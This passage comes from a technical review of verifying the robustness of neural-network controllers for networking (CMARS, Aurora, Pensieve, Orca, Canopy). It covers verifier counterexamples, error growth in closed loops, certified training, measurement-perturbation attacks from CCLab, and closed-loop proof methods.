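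| 3 hidden layers, 15 levels (Marabou) | 56 | 0 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 hidden layers, 30 levels (Gurobi) | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

With 15 levels, adding a layer made the network much less robust. Zangooei and colleagues reasonably conclude that deeper networks aren't necessarily safer, but with only one trained network of each kind, the difference could also come from chance in training.

No verifier was best in every case. For the network with three layers and 15 levels, Marabou found counterexamples for 41 pairs and Gurobi for 24. Because 41 is odd, at least one of the 15 timeouts must be the reverse of a pair with a known counterexample. Swapping the two inputs of that counterexample would resolve the timed-out query, unless the perturbed input lies outside X.

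The most striking counterexample, the jump from 3 to 29 resource units mentioned earlier, comes from the network with two layers and 30 levels. A perturbation of 0.001, a tenth of the permitted ε, changes the output by 26 units, which is more than 80% of the total. If the number of devices were normalised over a range from 0 to 1,000, for example, this perturbation would be a difference of one device.

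All the features are low at this input. Traffic is light, the slice uses few resources, and it has had no recent violations of its service agreement. A test that left out the lowest 15% of each feature's range would probably have missed this input.

Gurobi found solutions for only two of the 210 queries. One must be the switch from 3 to 29, and the other is almost certainly the reverse. If so, Gurobi proved that no perturbation up to 0.01 can cause any other jump of 16 or more units in the range it searched. An engineer could therefore focus on the switch between 3 and 29, for example by capping the allocation when the cell is almost idle.

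Such jumps occur in more than one trained network. In 2023, Zangooei and colleagues had already found one in a CMARS network with a single hidden layer, where a perturbation of 0.0001 changed the allocation by 16 of 30 units.

### Whether the counterexamples occur in use

A verifier's counterexample can contain any combination of values within the limits, including combinations that no network would produce. It therefore shows how the policy would respond to an input, but not that the controller will ever receive that input.

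The CMARS counterexample involves an almost idle cell, and many cells are almost idle at night. It is less certain that all 19 features ever take values close enough to those in the counterexample, because the allocation can jump only if the original input lies very near the decision boundary. If the inputs from an idle cell were spread evenly over a width of 0.1 across that boundary, a perturbation of up to 0.001 could change the decision for about 2% of them. If the inputs never came near the boundary, it would change the decision for none of them.

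The size of the jump is also a poor measure of harm. Giving 29 units to one slice wastes capacity, but in an idle cell the other slices hardly need it. The cut from 9 units to 1 mentioned earlier, in the network with two layers and 15 levels, may be more serious because it happens while queues are about half full, many devices are active, and the slice has recently had violations of its service agreement. It could cause further violations.

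Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs, especially unusual histories of measurements, may rarely occur. They argue that including too many inputs can't invalidate a proof, and that an engineer can rule out an unrealistic counterexample by narrowing the input limits.

The reply is correct for proofs, but including unrealistic inputs makes counterexamples weaker evidence. A counterexample is only a possible fault until someone shows that a similar input can occur. Unrealistic inputs can also slow verification so much that a query times out even if the policy is robust at every realistic input.

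If engineers narrow the range to inputs that appear in their traces, they lose verification's main advantage over testing on those traces, which is finding faults in rare states. It's safer to exclude only impossible inputs, such as traffic from a slice with no active devices. Some impossible combinations will remain in the range, because many verifiers accept only linear conditions.

For the remaining counterexamples, a tester can try to reproduce the state in a simulator. For CMARS, this means simulating a nearly idle cell with a few devices, recording the controller's inputs, and checking local robustness at each one with ε = 0.001. If the allocation jumps at any recorded input, the fault can occur at least in simulation. If it never jumps, the tester can reasonably give that counterexample lower priority, but hasn't proved that the fault can't occur.

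## From a single decision to the running controller

A controller's action changes the network, and the network's response becomes the controller's next input. A limit on how much one decision can change therefore doesn't limit how far a connection can drift over many decisions.

Let e(t) be the difference, at step t, between the input in a disturbed run and the input in an undisturbed one. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing difference by k and adds a new error ε:

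e(t+1) = k·e(t) + ε

Starting from zero, the difference develops as follows:

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00ε | 1.0ε |
| 2 | 1.50ε | 2.1ε |
| 5 | 1.94ε | 6.1ε |
| 10 | 2.00ε | 15.9ε |
| 26 | 2.00ε | 109ε |

With k = 0.5, the error settles at 2ε, because half of 2ε plus a new ε is 2ε again. With k = 1.1, the error grows without limit. If ε is 0.01 of a feature's range, the error exceeds the whole range at step 26. In a real network, the growth would stop at a physical limit, such as a full buffer.

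The factor k depends on both the controller and the network. Let x be the amount by which a queue exceeds its target length, and suppose that each step adds the action u and other traffic ε to x. The policy u = −0.5x removes half of the excess at each step, so k = 0.5. The policy u = 0.1x adds to the excess, so k = 1.1. At any input, a perturbation of 0.01 changes the first policy's action by 0.005 and the second's by 0.001. A local robustness test with a tolerance of 0.002 would therefore fail the first policy, even though it keeps the queue stable, and pass the second, which lets the queue overflow.

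### Robust policies that fail and fragile ones that recover

A constant policy is the extreme case. If u is always 0, no perturbation of any size changes the action, so the policy is robust even with d = 0. But k is then 1, and the queue grows by ε at every step because the controller never reacts to it. A robustness requirement therefore makes sense only alongside a requirement that the controller performs well.

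A fragile decision, however, may do little harm. Suppose Pensieve has 6 seconds of buffered video, the network delivers 1250 kilobits per second, and a measurement error makes Pensieve choose a bitrate of 300 kilobits per second instead of 1200. The viewer sees 4 seconds of poor picture, but the chunk arrives in about 1 second and the next decision can return to 1200. If the error instead makes Pensieve choose 4300, the chunk takes almost 14 seconds to arrive. The buffer runs empty and the video stops for nearly 8 seconds, and Pensieve's next decision comes too late to prevent this.

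Repeated errors are worse than isolated ones, particularly for Aurora, because each new rate is calculated from the last. The reversal from 0.25 to −0.25 lowers Aurora's rate by 1.2% if it happens once, and would lower it by 46% if it happened in 50 consecutive intervals.

A tester can record both the changed decisions and their consequences. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, do this for agents that relieve overloaded lines in an electricity grid. They perturb the agent's input but not the grid itself. They count how often the action changes, score how similar the new action is to the original, and add up the lost reward. They also count the steps until the grid fails and measure how much reward the agent loses before it recovers. Their random measurement errors last six steps, or 30 minutes, on average. The same measures would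 suit a network controller, with a stalled video or an idle link in place of a grid failure.

### Verification during training

Canopy learns with feedback from a verifier. *Canopy* is the latest paper on the method, but the figures below come from the 2024 version, C3, by Yang and colleagues.

Their robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the observed queuing delay change the congestion window by at most 1%. Under Orca's rule for setting the window, the network's output a can then change by only about 0.007 on its scale from −1 to 1. The permitted error is a percentage of the current delay, not of the feature's range, so it is tiny when the queue is short. Half a millisecond of processing noise exceeds it whenever the queuing delay is below 10 milliseconds.

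At each training step, the verifier takes the current input and lets the queuing delay vary by up to 5% while keeping the other features at their observed values. It then uses abstract interpretation, which runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs and returns a set containing every possible output. Yang and colleagues use the simplest form, interval propagation, and split the range of delays into five parts to tighten the bounds. This gives a range of possible windows for each part.

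A yes-or-no verdict on this range would give the learner little guidance, because nearly every early attempt would fail. The verifier instead grades each range by the share of it that lies within the tolerance. If the window could change by anything from −1% to +3%, half of the range is acceptable and the grade is 0.5. A range from −40% to +60% gets 0.02. Both would fail a yes-or-no check, but the grade shows that the first is much closer to passing. The training reward is then

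0.75 × Orca's usual reward + 0.25 × the verifier's grade.

The extra work slows training. For a second property, which forbids raising the window when delays are long or cutting it when they are short, training ran at 6.2 rounds per second, compared with 29.6 for Orca. The grade is useful because better average performance can come with weaker guarantees. In the same experiment, as Orca trained without using the grade, its usual reward rose but its grade for this property fell.

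For the final evaluation, Yang and colleagues split the range of delays into 50 parts at every step and counted how many the verifier could certify. With training for robustness, the verifier certified an average of up to 81% of the parts on recorded cellular traces and 68% on synthetic ones. It certified all 50 parts at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca.

Orca may be less fragile than its figure suggests. A certificate can fail because the bounds are loose, even if the network isn't sensitive, and only Canopy's training rewarded tight bounds. The certificates cover only the inputs that occurred during the test, one decision at a time. Even on the better set of traces, about 30% of Canopy's decisions had no complete certificate.

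Yang and colleagues also compared Orca with the robustness-trained controller without relying on the verifier. They added random errors of up to 5% to the queuing delay and ran both controllers on 22 traces, five times each. Orca's use of the link dropped by up to 18%, while the other controller's never dropped by more than 2%. On some traces the noise helped Orca by pushing it out of a poor decision. This is good evidence that the training reduced sensitivity to the kind of error it targeted, but random noise rarely produces the worst sequence of errors.

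### Penalties on output changes

Engineers can also discourage sensitivity without a verifier, by adding a penalty to the training objective. Shen and colleagues proposed this for reinforcement learning in 2020. In its simplest form, the penalty at a training input x is

c · max |π(x + s) − π(x)| over all s with |sᵢ| ≤ ε,

where c sets how much smoothness counts relative to reward.

The penalty guarantees nothing about the finished policy. Finding the exact maximum at every training input would take too long, so training uses a gradient search, which can miss the maximum, as it did in the worked example of a policy with a bend. The penalty also applies only to inputs that occur in training, and training can leave a large penalty at a few of them if that increases the reward elsewhere. If c is very large, the easiest solution is a constant policy.

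A policy that responds smoothly to its input may still act unsteadily over time. In *CCLab*, Chen and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of the congestion window changed on one difficult trace. The average was 7.3 for Canopy and 7.1 for Orca, compared with 2.2 to 4.5 for four hand-written rules. Canopy's window was no steadier than Orca's, despite Canopy's training. This is compatible with a smooth response to input, because the link's capacity really was changing, and a controller can ignore a 5% measurement error and still follow a large change in capacity.

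### An attacker in the loop

*CCLab* also independently tests Canopy in operation. Its attacker observes the network at every monitoring interval and falsifies the minimum round-trip time by up to 5% or 50%, but can't change the link, the packets or the controller's program. Chen and colleagues use the attack to represent measurement noise and bias, and to find out how much each controller depends on this one signal. They don't claim that a real attacker would have this access.

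The first attacker's objective was to minimise the reward used to train Orca and Canopy, which combines throughput, loss and delay. The results were hard to compare because the attacker mainly lengthened the queues of these two learned controllers, but reduced link use and shortened queues for BBR and TCP Vegas. A sender that slows down normally gets a shorter queue, so BBR and TCP Vegas hadn't clearly performed worse overall. The second attacker's objective was therefore only to reduce link use, with a penalty whenever queuing delay fell below its level without the attack.

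On the simulated traces described earlier, the two learned controllers lost the least link use at 50%. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on three recorded cellular traces:

| Controller | Link use: none / 5% / 50% | Average queuing delay in ms: none / 5% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | 83.2% / 83.2% / 78.9% | 29.4 / 31.6 / 29.2 |
| Canopy | 91.2% / 92.6% / 90.1% | 39.8 / 45.8 / 45.6 |
| BBR | 90.1% / 85.5% / 83.1% | 29.1 / 29.2 / 30.7 |
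| TCP Vegas | 80.0% / 77.9% / 68.5% | 12.5 / 12.4 / 13.3 |

The learned controllers again lost the least at 50%. The paper describes the changes at 5% as minimal for all four, although BBR lost almost 5 points.

Random errors within the same limits gave less orderly results. Orca's link use rose slightly on both sets of traces, while BBR's fell by about 9 points on each, and BBR's queuing delay also fell.

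### Whether certified controllers did better

Canopy did better than Orca on link use under attack, but worse on delay in the cellular traces. Its queue there grew by about 15% at both perturbation sizes, while Orca's grew by 8% at the smaller size and shrank slightly at the larger one.

Canopy's small loss of link use may come partly from its longer queue. A link stays busy as long as packets are waiting, so a long queue can keep errors in the window from reducing link use. On the simulated traces, the average queuing delay without an attack was 19 milliseconds for Canopy and 4 for Orca. On a path with a minimum round-trip time of 20 milliseconds, a window that produces a 19-millisecond queue can shrink by almost half before the link runs idle, while one that produces a 4-millisecond queue can shrink by only a sixth. Two equally sensitive policies could therefore lose very different amounts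 of link use.

The learned controllers' advantage over the hand-written rules could also come from the hand-written rule inside them. Orca and Canopy adjust the window set by TCP CUBIC, which responds mainly to packet loss. The false round-trip time reaches only the learned adjustment, while BBR uses the round-trip time directly to set its rate. Running CUBIC alone under the same attack wouldn't show whether CUBIC explains the advantage, since it would hardly react. A better test would replace the learned adjustment with a simple hand-written one that uses the minimum round-trip time.

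Some of the baseline figures also disagree. Without an attack, Orca uses 81.4% of the link on 14 simulated traces in one experiment, but 94.1% on the simulated dataset in another. The dataset's four additional traces can't explain the difference, because Orca would have to use an average of 139% of the link on them. If 94.1% is closer to correct, Orca and Canopy use an undisturbed link about equally well, and Orca's losses under attack need to be measured again.

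When the attacker varied the link's capacity instead of the measurements, Canopy again lost less performance than Orca, but its link utilization was lower to begin with. On random capacity traces, Orca used 95.6% of the link and Canopy used 89.7%. On the worst traces for each controller, Orca used 83.5% and Canopy used 82.7%, so an operator who cares about the worst case would see little difference between them.

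Training on difficult traces, without a verifier, also helped. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training on a selection of traces, 20% of which were hostile capacity traces. On the trace that their attacker had designed against Orca, link use rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, above Canopy's 86.7%. They don't report whether the training set included that trace. When hostile traces made up 10% of the selection, link use on the same trace fell to 80.1%, and when they made up 80%, link use on ordinary random traces fell to 34%. These erratic results suggest that chance in training has a large effect on performance, so one retrained network is weak evidence for or against the method.

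Neither *CCLab* nor C3 shows that certified decisions themselves protect a connection. To test this, an engineer could train several copies of the controller with the verifier's grade and several without it, match them for average queue length, and check whether the copies with more certified steps lose less performance under the same attack.

### Proofs that hold at every step

Closed-loop verification covers the controller and its surroundings together. One approach is to look for an invariant set, a set of states that the system can never leave once inside. In the recursion with k = 0.5, the range from −2ε to 2ε is invariant for errors of up to ε in either direction. Halving any value in this range gives a value between −ε and ε, and adding a new error keeps the result between −2ε and 2ε. This calculation covers every future step and every sequence of such errors. With k = 1.1, no bounded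 range is invariant.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, apply the idea to a neural network that controls a physical system:

1. Assume that the measurements stay within some range.
2. Use a verifier to bound the policy's action over that whole range.
3. Use the system's equations to calculate how large the measurements can become, given those actions and the worst perturbations.
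4. If they stay within the assumed range, the proof is complete. Otherwise, enlarge the range and repeat.

For instance, suppose that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the perturbation satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1. Assume that x stays between −1 and 1, and that the verifier shows that the action satisfies |u| ≤ 0.2 over this range. Each step halves x and adds at most 0.3 to its magnitude, so if x starts at 0, |x| never exceeds 0.6. This is within the assumed range, so the assumption holds at every step. The argument uses only a bound on the action, so it also works for a policy that switches abruptly between discrete actions.

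Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The policy had 16 neurons per hidden layer, and the perturbation affected only the measured angle. They proved that an error of up to 0.074 degrees at every step could never tilt the pole by more than 0.7 degrees. This error is 5.3 times the largest they could certify with a Lipschitz constant.

Random simulation greatly understated the worst case. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the largest tilt in a million steps was 0.07 degrees. An attack calculated from the system's equations produced a tilt of 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds. It timed the errors to match the natural swing of the cart and pole, so each one added to the effect of the last, whereas random errors mostly cancel. Together, the proof and the attack place the worst case between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees for the linear model of the cart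 that Wang and colleagues used here.

They also report that many policies with a perfect reward in training became unstable in longer simulations. Training runs last for a fixed time, so a slowly growing error may not matter before the run ends. A network controller trained on short connections could have the same weakness.

### The size of current closed-loop problems

A second approach starts from a range of states and calculates, step by step, every state the system can reach. Small overestimates can grow quickly. In the queue example without other traffic, the stable policy u = −0.5x halves the excess x at each step. If x is between −1 and 1, the action is between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that adds these ranges without tracking how they are related gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next step. After ten steps, its bound on the size of x is about 58, while the true bound is about 0.001. Better tools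 keep the action as a formula in x, so the terms can cancel.

A yearly competition tracks progress on such problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same benchmarks as the year before. Three of them give an idea of the size:

| System | State variables | Controller network | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that follows another car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50, over 5 seconds |
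| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 10, over 5 seconds |
| Unicycle that drives to a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 50, over 10 seconds |

The starting ranges are narrow. For example, the unicycle's first coordinate starts between 9.50 and 9.55, and the proof must show that it reaches a region around zero. One of the tools, immrax, treats the controller as if it acted continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

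These neural networks are about as large as Aurora's, so size isn't the main obstacle for network controllers. The benchmarks come with exact equations of motion, but no such equations exist for an internet path, where the next throughput depends on other people's traffic.

### Model checking for Aurora

whiRL, the tool that checked sequences of Aurora's decisions, uses ranges of permitted measurements instead of equations. Consecutive inputs must share the same history, shifted by one place, but the newest measurement can be anything in its range. whiRL can find a bad sequence of up to k decisions, but finding none for k = 8 doesn't rule one out for k = 9.

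Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add k-induction, which can prove a property for runs of any length. The verifier looks for k consecutive steps that avoid the desired action, starting from any state, not just an initial one. If no such steps exist, the controller can never go longer than k steps without taking the action. The tool alternates between this check and the search for a counterexample, raising k by one each round until either succeeds.

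They list all four of the Aurora properties described earlier as settled with k at most 2. Two of those have known counterexamples, so the other two were presumably proved. One of the presumably proved properties is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when losses are high. The earlier search had timed out on this property, so the change of method made a large difference.

When a property fails, the same tool can search for a weaker one that holds. For example, Aurora doesn't always lower its rate immediately when it sends at least twice as many packets as the receiver acknowledges. The tool uses binary search between 2 and an upper limit chosen by the user to find a ratio of sent to acknowledged packets above which Aurora always lowers its rate immediately. An engineer could then add a hand-written rule for lower ratios.

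Because the model of the network is loose, these proofs hold on any path whose measurements stay within the ranges, but someone must check whether a counterexample could continue on a real network. In one of Aurora's failures, it keeps lowering its rate on an excellent link. This can plausibly last, because a slower sender keeps the queue empty and the measurements excellent. For Pensieve, a sequence of download times that looks possible at each step might require a throughput that no single connection would produce.

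Canopy doesn't check sequences. Yang and colleagues explain that checking them would require a model of how the network responds to each action, and that such a model generally depends on strong assumptions about the network.
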